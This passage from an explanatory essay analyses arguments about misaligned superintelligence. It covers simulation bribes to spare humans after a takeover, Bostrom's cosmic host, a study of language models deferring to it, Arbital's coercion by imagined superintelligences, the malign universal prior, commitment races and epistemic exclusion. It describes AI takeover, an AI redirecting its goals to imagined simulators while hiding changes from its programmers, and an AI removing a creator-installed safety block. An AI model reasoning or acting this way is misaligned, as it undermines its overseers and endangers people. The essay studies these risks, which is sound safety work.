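To decide whether to spare people, the AI also has to compare the reward with the sacrifice. Let *p* now be the probability that the AI is in a simulation. If its world is real, sparing people costs it a fraction *c* of the universe. If its world is a simulation, the simulators pay it a fraction *k* of their universe, which is assumed to be the same size. Sparing people is then worthwhile when

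*pk* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If *p* is 0.01 and *c* is one billionth, *k* must exceed about one ten-millionth. A low probability of being in a simulation can therefore be enough reason to spare people if doing so takes few resources.

Matolcsi illustrates the trade with a reward of ten planets for sparing one. For that trade to be worthwhile, *p* has to exceed one eleventh, or about 9%. But the AI may lose more by expanding later than by giving up the Earth. If it left people alive, it couldn't turn the whole planet into a factory for space probes, which might delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. He estimates that this yearly loss could be as much as one hundred-millionth if other civilisations are also expanding.

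| What sparing people costs the AI | Smallest payment if *p* is 1% | Smallest payment if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One year's delay, with no other civilisations expanding | 1 part in 50 million | 1 part in 5 billion |
| One billionth of the universe | 1 part in 10 million | 1 part in 1 billion |
| One year's delay, with other civilisations expanding | 1 part in 1 million | 1 part in 100 million |

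Matolcsi expects enough people to care about saving their families to provide compensation of about one ten-millionth. That would be enough for the most demanding case in the table only if *p* were above 9%.

These payments are too small to stop an AI from killing people to win. If its world is real, raising its chance of controlling the universe by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a thousandth of the universe, or 10,000 times a payment of one ten-millionth. Matolcsi would reduce the payment for each person the AI kills, but he accepts that an AI in a hurry might still use weapons of mass destruction. His scheme mainly gives an AI a reason to spare the survivors after a takeover.

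### Why more simulations may not help

People would run the simulations only in worlds where they had succeeded, so the AI also has to consider how often that happens. Suppose people succeed in a fraction *a* of worlds and run *N* simulations in each. In every other world, one real AI takes over. The AI's credence that it is in a simulation becomes

*p* = *aN*/(*aN* + 1 − *a*).

If people succeed in only 1% of worlds, they need 99 simulations to bring *p* to 50% and 9,801 to bring it to 99%. Matolcsi therefore suggests that the winners should run more simulations if success turns out to have been unlikely.

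However, they also have to pay every simulated AI that cooperates. Putting this value of *p* into the rule for sparing people gives

*aNk* > (1 − *a*)*c*.

Here *Nk* is the total reward that the winners give to AIs in each successful world. If *a* is 1%, that total must exceed 99*c*, however many AIs share it. Running more simulations makes the AI more confident that it is in one, but each AI then gets a smaller share of the same total.

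Soares and several other commenters argued for this reason that the number of simulations doesn't matter. An AI that reasoned well about decisions would need only an accurate prediction that the winners would reward it, which makes the scheme a form of acausal trade. Matolcsi agreed, but thought the first AI to take over might not reason that well. People often respond to how likely something feels, and an AI might too, so he would still run many simulations.

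The formula for *p* also assumes that both kinds of world exist, or at least that the AI should reason as if they did. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, describes a quantum coin toss that determines whether a simulator arises who creates vast numbers of simulations. If only one outcome occurs, an observer might put the chance of being in a simulation at about 50%, but if both occur in separate branches of reality, almost all observers in that position are in simulations. An observer could also reach a high figure by treating its own existence as evidence for worlds with many observers, though philosophers disagree about whether that inference is legitimate. For an AI that rejects that inference and believes in only one world, *p* equals *a*, however many simulations people promise to run.

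### Soares's objections

Soares's essay mostly argues against schemes weaker than Matolcsi's. Soares argues that people today can't build a simulation that would fool a superintelligence. He says they also can't buy half the universe from an AI by offering it less than half in return, or pay it with resources that it gave them. He also argues that a sensible AI would ignore threats. Matolcsi accepted these points but thought none of them applied to his proposal, which asks for one planet and pays for it with resources from worlds where people succeeded. The proposal also leaves an uncooperative AI with a computer to run on, so he doesn't regard it as a threat.

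In the discussions that followed each essay, Soares raised several objections that do apply. One is that the winners may be extremely rare. Someone who is 20% confident that people will succeed shouldn't conclude that they succeed in 20% of the quantum branches that start from the present. The outcome may already be settled by facts that nobody yet knows, such as how hard the technical problem is. If success would take 75 separate coin tosses all landing the right way, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would contain winners. They could hardly buy a single star for the losers even if they paid with everything they had. (Soares later explained that he chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which a star becomes unaffordable, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.)

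Matolcsi replied that the winners could come from civilisations that diverged from ours 200 years ago, not just from branches that split off today, as long as those civilisations were similar enough to think of the same proposal. He also argued that small accidents can change a great deal within a few years, since researchers fall ill and wars halt computer chip production. If the outcome were as fixed as Soares suggested, Matolcsi said, Soares's own work on AI safety would hardly affect it. Soares answered that people can have good reason to act even in a deterministic world, because they don't know which outcome is determined.

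Going further back makes winners more common, but Soares pointed out that it also gives them more people to rescue. People who split off from us last year might regard us as almost themselves, but nearly all of them would share our fate. The winners among those who split off centuries ago would have a huge number of doomed populations to choose from and no special attachment to ours.

Soares also doubted that distant winners could direct resources to the particular AI that threatened us. Misaligned AIs might want paperclips, gold obelisks or anything else, and the winners would have trouble working out what each one valued. They would also have trouble distinguishing civilisations that arose and failed from ones that merely could have. If only one plausible civilisation in 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) were real, almost all the resources they gave would go towards saving populations that never existed.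 He thought the true ratio could easily be far worse.

Matolcsi answered that the winners could simulate the development of many AIs and reward each one with whatever it valued, without having to identify anyone. If 1% of misaligned AIs want paperclips, about 1% of the simulated ones should too. A real AI that wants paperclips then has as much reason to cooperate as an AI with any other goal.

The winners might also prefer to use their resources for something else. Soares guessed that one large universe full of people is worth more than two smaller ones, which would make rescuing a lost Earth a bad trade. Matolcsi thought it was enough that some people disagreed and could contribute from their own share. Other commenters doubted that anyone can make a promise today that will bind them after they have won. One compared it to a child promising to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi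 then weakened his pledge, saying he would advocate the scheme and contribute to it unless someone discovered a serious reason against it. If an AI thought the winners were only 50% likely to keep their promise, they would have to offer it twice as much.

Other simulators could make competing offers. If the AI gives a 5% chance to simulators who reward it for sparing people and another 5% to simulators who give the same reward for destroying them, the two offers cancel out. Even a small disadvantage to sparing people would then be enough for the AI not to do it. Hostile simulators could also use the AI's uncertainty to make their own demands, and a victorious AI might create simulations to reassure its younger self that it could safely ignore people. Matolcsi replies that such an AI would have to offer more than people who value the Earth far more than any other planet. He also considers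 a successful humanity the most obvious candidate for simulating this moment in history, although he concedes that an AI might think of many others.

### Where the exchange ended

Matolcsi proposed settling the dispute with a bet before a panel of judges. While the two worked out the terms privately, Soares withdrew his objection about directing compensation. He agreed that simulators don't have to guess which civilisations are real. They could watch the region they control until an alien species was about to launch a misaligned AI, then use that AI as their test case. Even if they did have to guess, an AI should accept their offer as long as it couldn't tell its own case from a simulated one and the simulated AIs had the same mix of values as the real ones.

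Soares didn't accept Matolcsi's larger conclusion. In his view, the concealment is unnecessary. Simulators who secretly test an AI and then give it two stars for giving up one could instead approach it openly, buy the survivors for one star, and give it the second as a gift. The scheme therefore amounts to an AI selling people to aliens. Some aliens might treat those people kindly, but others might want them for their own purposes, so he expected any such future to be strange rather than pleasant. He still thought a takeover would most likely end with everyone dead.

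Matolcsi still favoured running simulations, because they would give an AI a reason for restraint even if it found no aliens nearby. But another commenter questioned whether a simulation could be good enough to fool a superintelligence, and Soares agreed that this might be very hard. If the AI can tell that its world is real, distant simulators have much less to offer it. The strongest remaining doubts are therefore about whether the AI would be fooled and how much anyone would give it. On Matolcsi's own figures, giving the AI a total of one ten-millionth would make up for a year's delay that loses it one hundred-millionth only if people succeeded in more than about 9% of worlds.

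### Bostrom's cosmic host

Matolcsi's argument requires the AI to believe in simulators with a particular policy. Bostrom argues more broadly that an AI should respect the norms of powerful agents it has never observed. He calls these agents the "cosmic host", meaning the entity or group whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence. The host might consist of simulators, civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences or gods.

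He thinks a host probably exists because one could exist in several independent ways. Our world may be a simulation, in which case it has at least one simulator. The universe may also be large enough to contain advanced civilisations elsewhere, as ECL assumes. People might also create a superintelligence that later joins the host.

The host could use acausal trade to influence places it can't reach. For example, it might make paperclips for a distant AI that it predicted would spare people. The host's members could also predict and respond to one another's choices in this way, and some of their shared expectations might become norms.

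Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons for following such norms. Prudentially, members of the host may make their treatment of an AI, or of things it cares about, depend on how it behaves. Morally, he compares a newcomer to a traveller who shares a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. The traveller has some reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. The host's members may also understand morality better than people do, just as they presumably know more about almost everything else. Bostrom therefore wants people to design any superintelligence as a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates widely and doesn't insist that its makers' values always prevail.

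He adds that some prudential reasons may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have. Matolcsi's scheme has the same weakness, since his AI would stop cooperating if it learned, before changing its code, that its world was real. Moral reasons might last longer, but only in an AI that cared about morality.

### Doubts about the host

The argument for obeying the host depends on five conditions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a way that lets them predict one another, and at least some of them must coordinate over enormous distances. They must have stable preferences about places they don't control. Those preferences must give outsiders a reason to comply, and an AI must be able to discover what they are. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three.

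Human reasoning may be a poor guide to other minds. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that human-like intelligence evolved recently in a single lineage and that evolution does not tend towards it. Dolphins and octopuses are intelligent, but neither has developed anything like a radio telescope. Even civilisations that reasoned as people do might hide from their neighbours or take no interest in what happens elsewhere. Those that wanted to cooperate might wait thousands of years for a reply to each message. They could try to predict one another instead, but their predictions would be less reliable the more their minds differed.

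The reasons for deference also depend on who belongs to the host. If a few powerful civilisations force everyone else to obey, an AI has a reason to fear them but not necessarily a moral reason to agree with them. Bostrom recognises that the host's members might be anything from united to at war, and he suggests that even enemies might favour some common rules.

A defender could reply that caution is worthwhile even if the host is unlikely to exist, as long as obedience requires little sacrifice. The rule *pk* > (1 − *p*)*c* supports this reply only if the AI knows what it would be rewarded for. Matolcsi tells the AI exactly what to do, but Bostrom says little about what cosmic norms contain. An AI might decide that they protect weaker species, or that they favour giving the Earth's resources to someone else. It might not be able to settle the question by thought alone, because it may need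 evidence about actual civilisations to know whether any norms exist.

### How language models respond to the idea

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 project, tested whether written instructions could make language models favour the cosmic host. Six AI delegates, each representing a different moral outlook, revised a set of principles for a superintelligence. The project varied the voting weight of the delegate representing the cosmic host from 0% to 90%. It then included the resulting constitutions in several models' prompts and gave the models 30 moral dilemmas.

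Language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, the tested model chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's preferences. Most tests used three runs, which gave 90 answers for each model and constitution.

With no constitution, Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so in 3% to 7%, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in 0% to 11%. The 90% constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure to 35%, while the 10% constitution lowered it by 15 percentage points. Under the 90% constitution, Claude Opus 4.6's figure rose only 3 points, or about three answers in 90. Claude Opus 4.5's answers changed more, but mostly from protecting human welfare to reducing suffering.

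Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare. It kept only general advice about choosing policies that similar agents could all follow. For three models, it had a larger effect than the version that described the host:

| Model | Change in answers favouring the host, 90% constitution | Change, policy advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points | +26 points |
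| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 points | +20 points |

The Gemini models may therefore have been responding to the reasoning behind cooperation, not just to talk of aliens. But the shorter constitution also dropped a rule that gave priority to preventing severe suffering, which could explain part of the difference. In one dilemma about a machine that made trillions of simulated beings suffer, several models cited that rule when they turned against the host.

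The project also asked the models questions similar to Newcomb's problem. Under the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory. Claude Opus 4.5's answers moved 12 points in the same direction, but it had hardly become more favourable to the host. Accepting more of the reasoning behind distant cooperation therefore didn't lead it to defer to distant agents. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct moved away from evidential decision theory, so it is doubtful that its 20-point rise came from following the argument.

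## Coercion by distant superintelligences that an AI only imagines

Matolcsi hoped that an AI would spare people because it imagined simulators who would reward it for doing so. An AI that reasons this way could also imagine simulators with worse aims and start doing what they want. Thinking about distant minds at all would then be dangerous, and an AI that had never considered them would be safer.

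Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*. (Arbital was a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment.) He lists four things that could go wrong when an AI tries to model alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences or simulators:

- The AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence in such detail that the simulation is itself a dangerous mind, which could then take control of the AI that runs it.
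- It might decide that it is probably in a simulation, so that the true causes of its experiences are whatever the simulators want them to be.
- It might work out that a distant superintelligence would do something terrible unless it gave in to a demand. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI must rewrite its goals to fill the universe with paperclips and hide the change from its programmers.
- It might create beings that can think, and perhaps suffer, in the course of modelling the civilisation they belong to. Yudkowsky calls this mindcrime.

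An AI can give in to blackmail by a distant superintelligence that does not exist, and the beings in a detailed enough model of a civilisation could suffer even if the model resembled no real one. Unlike displacement, this suffering, called mindcrime, happens only when an AI tries to learn about others.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Arbital that he found the idea of a hostile simulated mind "really unconcerning". He argued that it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a much better route to powerful AI than whatever developers were already doing, which would mean their work was going very slowly. He also expected an AI with that much computing power to think about how it thinks, so the important question would be whether it judged its own weaknesses accurately. Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind a powerful AI whose goals lead it to use only a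 fraction of its abilities. A smaller mind inside it might be a threat if it lacked that restraint.

### How imagined simulators could redirect an AI's goals

An AI's goals can refer to things outside it. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* uses the example of an AI that tries to do what its programmers mean. When an instruction arrives, the AI works out who caused the keystrokes, models those people and tries to give them what they really want. The process could go wrong as follows:

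1. The AI considers that a distant superintelligence might want to control AI systems like itself.
2. It predicts that the superintelligence would therefore run many copies of it and give them the same inputs.
3. It can't distinguish itself from the copies, so it concludes that it is probably one of them.
4. In a copy, the simulator causes the keystrokes. The AI now takes "my programmers" to mean whoever or whatever the simulator has put in that role.
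5. It tries to give those programmers what they want, which is whatever the simulator has chosen.

Suppose an AI in a real laboratory expects there to be 999 simulated copies of itself. By the counting rule in Matolcsi's scheme, it is 99.9% sure that it is one of the copies. Its programmers ask for a cure for a disease, and they mean it. The AI thinks that the simulator's programmers would type the same words but secretly want paperclip factories, so it starts planning factories.

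Matolcsi's simulators have to reward the AI because it already knows what it wants. An AI with fixed goals also has a reason to ignore simulators who don't reward it. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.001 to its world being real, and be able to achieve a million units of its goal in the real world but only one in a simulation. Acting as if its world is real then has an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 units, compared with about 1 for acting as if it is simulated. An AI that is still finding out its goals can't make this comparison, because what it counts as a unit depends on who it believes its programmers are.

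A distant superintelligence affects the AI only through the AI's own model of it, which Arbital identifies as the immediate source of harm. If the AI never thought about distant minds, any number of copies of it elsewhere would make no difference to what it did. Arbital gives three conditions for the attack to work. The AI must treat itself as part of the physical world when it reasons about what causes its inputs. Its beliefs about its environment must be able to change its goals. It must expect distant superintelligences to care what happens here and to use a logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if its decision also set the conclusion of the same reasoning everywhere else, including in other agents' predictions of it. Such a superintelligence would run the copies because it expected the AI to predict that it would.

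The distant superintelligence would rather have the AI believe in the copies without making any. But an AI that predicted it well would recognize the bluff, and running copies of an early AI would take few resources compared with those in the region of space that the AI might go on to control. In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano regarded the AI's belief as a mistake caused by a failure of learning. The reply was that a superintelligence might really make a million copies, so a safeguard that removed only false beliefs would fail.

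Christiano distinguished a weak and a strong form of the problem. In the weak form, the AI makes a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, and people correct them. Developers would still have to make sure a few errors couldn't do serious damage, since every prediction system might make them at the same moment. In the strong form, the AI is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano hoped that after about a hundred failed predictions the AI would learn it wasn't in a simulation.

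How fast the AI learns whether it is in a simulation depends on what it expects the simulators to do. Suppose it expects a 1% chance that they will interfere at each important moment. Every moment that passes normally multiplies the odds of a simulation by 0.99, so it takes about 1,150 such moments to reduce the probability from 99.999% to 50%. If it expects them to stay hidden until one decisive moment, ordinary experience before then gives it no evidence either way.

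Arbital suggests that no AI should be able to cause a catastrophe purely because of what it believes about its environment. Some checks should depend on an input itself, such as a signal from a switch, rather than on the AI's theory of who sent it, because people can press a real switch whatever the AI believes about them.

### Reasoners inside short programs

A related argument concerns an idealised method of prediction. The universal prior, which many people call the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program *L* bits long has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. The probability of a string *x* is proportional to

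*P*(*x*) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ,

where the sum covers every program that prints *x*. Suppose the data so far are 0101. If the programs that print 01010 have three times the total weight of those that print 01011, the next bit is 0 with a probability of 75%.

The Solomonoff prior weights programs by their length, regardless of how long they take to run. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) describes four ways a program could predict what a person will type next. It could simulate the person's immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Simulating a universe takes vastly more computation than simulating a room, but the program could be shorter because a universe may have simpler starting conditions.

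To show why a roundabout program can be the shortest, Xu invents a version of the Python programming language in which the programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code. The shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is therefore to put normal Python in quotation marks and run it. If the new language had safety features that Python lacked, the shortest programs would bypass them.

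In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that much of the universal prior's weight could belong to programs that contain reasoners with aims of their own. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws. Life evolves in some of those universes, and intelligent beings spread through them.
2. The beings discover how simple their universe is. They realise that someone elsewhere may be using a program that contains them as a hypothesis.
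3. They work out which parts of their universe the program is likely to print as its output, and they take control of those parts.
4. They make the output match the data that the distant user is seeing. Programs that predict badly drop out, so theirs gains influence.
5. When the user faces an important decision, they change the prediction to get the result they want.

People could in principle do the same. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control its predictions by moving iron to or from the Moon.

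A short description may be enough to specify a universe with reasoners in it. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, and it can produce complicated patterns. Xu guesses that its rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading the output might take about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000, compared with at least a million bytes of observations behind an important decision. The estimate for the starting pattern is especially uncertain because nobody has found a pattern in the Game of Life that produces intelligence.

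The reasoners also choose what to predict. Xu estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours any given group of reasoners, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the reasoners could give the cases they care about between a billion and a trillion times as much weight, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

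Xu responds to the objection that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Nobody has to write the cheating into the program, Xu argues, because the program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and its inhabitants come up with the plan themselves. A second objection, that reasoners with different aims would cancel one another out, may fail because the simplest universe might have far more weight than the rest. Even if a hundred groups were equally influential, each could act with a probability of 1% and leave the other cases to its competitors.

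### Objections to the malign prior

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this undermines the reasoners' plan. They can influence the exact prior, but because they live inside computer programs, they can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it, so they can't predict how it will be used. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they couldn't influence that approximation. People who need answers in a reasonable time would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before giving an answer is extremely slow.

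A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay replied that the reasoners need only a rough understanding of the method. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals it uses to decide whom to trust, and exploit those signals without building a copy of the government. This is a fair point about influence in general, but the reasoners' plan requires far more precision, because they have to match a long series of someone else's observations without error and then choose the right moment to stop.

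Wyeth used to reject Christiano's malign prior argument but now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025). The universal prior does not assume that its user is running on a computer in the world being described. Under the prior, the data might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision maker's sensors. Hostile simulators care only about decision makers, so a program that contains them already includes most of that information. In Arbital's case, by contrast, the AI is vulnerable because it thinks of itself as a physical system that someone could copy.

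Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed. The hostile universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and contain enough computing power to run huge numbers of simulations. Its inhabitants must care strongly about other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who have the same idea. The victim must be able to reason about them. Each important moment that passes without interference is evidence against them, although this evidence accumulates slowly. He concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and he isn't sure whether the question matters for AI alignment.

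A bad prior can also cause problems without any simulators. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions as well as make predictions. Some universal priors make AIXI misbehave drastically, and the bias can last forever because AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct it. Christiano's hope that an AI would learn from failed predictions is therefore less likely to hold for an AI that acts. If the AI believes that simulators will punish disobedience, it may never disobey and so never discover that it was wrong.

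### When blackmail pays

Blackmail can work on an AI that knows exactly what its goals are. Suppose a threat gains the threatener 10 if the victim notices it and yields, and costs the threatener 2 to carry out otherwise. If the victim notices and yields with probability *m*, the threatener's expected payoff is

10*m* − 2(1 − *m*) = 12*m* − 2.

The threat is worth making when the probability *m* that the victim notices it and yields exceeds one sixth, or about 17%.

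| Chance that the victim notices | Chance that it yields if it notices | *m* | Threatener's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | −0.8 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | −0.8 |

Only near-total ignorance therefore protects a victim that always yields. The threat is still profitable if the victim's chance of noticing it, *m*, falls from 100% to 20%. If carrying out the threat reduces the threatener's payoff by only 0.1, *m* has to fall below about 1% to make the threat unprofitable, and a superintelligence with the resources of a galaxy might lose that little by carrying out most threats.

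For ignorance to protect the victim, the threatener also has to know that the victim is ignorant. Suppose the victim loses 10 by yielding and 30 if the threatener carries out the threat. A threatener that wrongly puts *m* at 30% expects to gain 1.6, so it makes the threat. The victim doesn't notice and loses 30, when it could have lost only 10 by noticing the threat and yielding. If there is no threatener, the ignorant AI loses nothing, while an AI that imagines one and yields loses 10.

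To extort an AI without sending it messages, a distant superintelligence needs a detailed model of the AI's mind, and the AI needs a detailed model of the superintelligence's mind. If the AI believed only that hostile minds exist, it wouldn't know what they demanded, and different hostile minds would presumably demand different things.

A policy of never yielding to threats could protect an AI that knows about them. Under this policy, *m* is zero however much the AI knows, and a threatener that predicts the AI's refusal has no reason to threaten it. The AI has to keep to the policy even when yielding would mean a smaller loss at the time. An AI that considered only the consequences from that point on would give up 10 to avoid losing 30, so it would be worth threatening.

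The AI also has to recognise a threat in order to refuse it. In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one reader proposed refusing to do what simulators want, because they would interfere only with an agent that gives in. Another replied that the agent gets its view of the situation from its prior. If the simulators have influenced that prior, the agent might predict that most of its options lead to disaster. It would see this as a fact about the world rather than a threat, so it wouldn't apply a policy of refusing threats.

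### Commitment races

Refusing threats is a commitment, and the other side can make commitments too. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such agents are bullies who threaten anyone likely to give in, but also cowards who give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other.

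An agent is at a disadvantage if it learns of another agent's commitment before making its own, regardless of which one commits earlier in time. Suppose two AI systems must divide 10 units and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. If one has committed to demanding 8 and the other works this out before making its own commitment, the second does best by accepting 2. Not knowing about the first system would have protected the second from this coercion, but the second might then have committed to 8 as well, leaving both with nothing.

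A commitment to resist bullying can have the same result. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Because their definitions differ, they end up at war when they meet years later.

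The gap between the two definitions can be small. Suppose the systems have 10 units to divide, but B can use at most 5 of them. The Nash solution gives each side 5, because that split maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 6.7 and B about 3.3, which is two thirds of the most each could gain. If A uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B uses the Nash solution, they claim 11.7 units between them. Each wants only what it considers fair, but thinks the other is trying to coerce it.

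Kokotajlo argues that even a clever superintelligence might make such a commitment, because the pressure is to commit early, before it has thought carefully. All the agents would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing sooner. People rarely carry out ruinous threats, but AI systems might do so more often because they could bind themselves by changing their own code, and because they might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a reputation for weakness. An AI foolish enough to rush into commitments might also fall for other bad arguments and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't rely on it. He describes his claims as weakly held and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

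*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an AI could resist influence from distant agents by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim is only that, if both sides race to commit and their demands overlap a little, the proposed solution might stop the overlap from turning into a disaster. In the example above, the dispute would be over 1.7 units.

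### Would a practical AI reason this way?

The simplest objection is that no useful AI would let speculation about aliens decide what it does. Christiano, who did much to develop the argument about the universal prior, has some sympathy with this view. He commented on Arbital that warnings AI researchers will dismiss as crazy need stronger evidence, because poorly supported ones make it harder to raise serious concerns that also sound strange. He also doubted that existing techniques would accept the simulation argument with extreme confidence. Even AIXI considers predictors that reject the argument, and some of them are quite simple.

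The objection is strongest against the universal prior, which no machine can calculate, but some people think the prior was never essential. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that a more general argument can replace the part that relies on it. A reviewer of Xu's essay argues that any powerful AI is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to explain, and can work out what sorts of civilisation are likely to exist.

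The reviewer tells a story about seven wizards who summon a highly intelligent mind to save their world. The mind wants to help whoever summoned it, and it soon understands the world's physics. But it can't explain why it is the summoned mind and not a milkmaid. It works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate exactly its point of view, which would explain the coincidence. It concludes that those civilisations are its true summoners and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

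Another commenter on Xu's essay thought people aren't motivated this way. He said no argument about other universes would persuade him to stab his family, because the people in front of us motivate us much more than abstract concepts do. He thought someone in the mind's position would probably want to help the wizard in the room. The reviewer replied that people have done terrible things because they believed gods would send them to heaven or hell. The commenter thought such people usually had more direct motives, such as wanting to fit in or hearing voices.

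Neither side of this debate points to a real system that has obeyed a superintelligence it only imagined. The universal prior is a weak reason to worry about practical systems. The redirected goal is a better one, because it requires only that the AI understand a published argument and have goals that depend on who it thinks is giving the instructions. Developers who want an AI to learn its goals from them are proposing to give it goals of this kind.

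## Building an AI that does not think about other minds

A distant superintelligence can coerce an AI only through the AI's model of it, so one defence is to build an AI that never forms such a model. Yudkowsky has described a narrow version of this idea, in which the AI doesn't think about aliens, and a broader one, in which it also avoids modelling human minds in depth, and possibly its own.

### A ban on thinking about aliens

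Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that the first advanced AI should not think about aliens unless its makers are extremely confident that it is robust and shares their values. He knew of no task that would require such thoughts unless the AI was a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts Sovereigns with "genies", which carry out limited orders from people. A genie ordered to cure a disease would not need to know who lives near other stars, but a Sovereign that planned to settle the galaxy would.

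He sees two difficulties. An AI with ambitious goals has a practical reason to consider other agents, because they could help or hinder it. The AI in the earlier example gained by finding out whether its possible neighbour existed, so it would have a reason to get around a ban on asking. A genie usually has less reason, since nothing it could learn about aliens would change how it repairs a bridge.

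The other difficulty is that ordinary questions lead to the subject. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when the galaxy contains so many stars. Perhaps intelligent life is rare, or civilisations hide or destroy themselves, or our world is a simulation. An AI that works through these explanations will soon be thinking about simulators, which the ban was meant to prevent. If it knows enough astronomy, it could notice the puzzle without anyone asking.

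An AI that does enough tasks will probably be reminded of other minds eventually, even if such reminders are rare. If each task independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising the subject, the AI's chance of never encountering it is 37% over 1,000 tasks and less than 1% over 5,000.

### Why it is hard to leave out one topic

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) discusses the general problem of building an AI that doesn't model some part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way that limits how well it can predict. The AI must also not want to remove the restriction when it examines its own design. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to achieve this.

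It is hard to keep an AI from knowing one particular fact because most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky asks how one could build an AI that predicts everything except what is in your basement. The contents of the basement affect your electricity bill, what you buy and how often you go downstairs. An AI that tries to predict all of these well might construct something that isn't technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. The same problem arises in mathematics. To keep an AI from knowing whether 333 is a prime number, its designers might have to stop it from adding the digits, because their sum, 9, shows that 333 is divisible by 9. They would also have to consider what happens when someone asks it to multiply 3 by 111.

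Aliens may be easier to leave out than a basement. According to Arbital, excluding them shouldn't disturb the rest of the AI's picture of the world, because we can't see any. Yudkowsky also notes that the exclusion only has to be good enough for its purpose. An AI that vaguely suspects aliens exist, but never works out what a particular superintelligence would demand, is already safe from blackmail that requires a detailed model. Excluding aliens would be harder if a real signal from them arrived, because they would then be the best explanation of something the AI could observe.

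Banning an AI from thinking about aliens probably can't make it completely unaware of them. Some part of the AI, or a separate monitor, has to recognise that a line of thought is about aliens before stopping it. If part of the AI does this, the AI has the concept of an alien and is only avoiding it.

The essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a capable AI would remove a block that stopped it from thinking about distant superintelligences. Suppose the AI reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a mysterious figure whose delayed replies suggest that he may not be on Earth. The AI realises that it can't be sure who its own creators are either, and then notices the block. Its creators probably installed the block to protect it, but aliens who had already taken control of the AI and were posing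 as its creators would want the same block. An AI loyal to its real creators would therefore remove the block to check whether this had happened.

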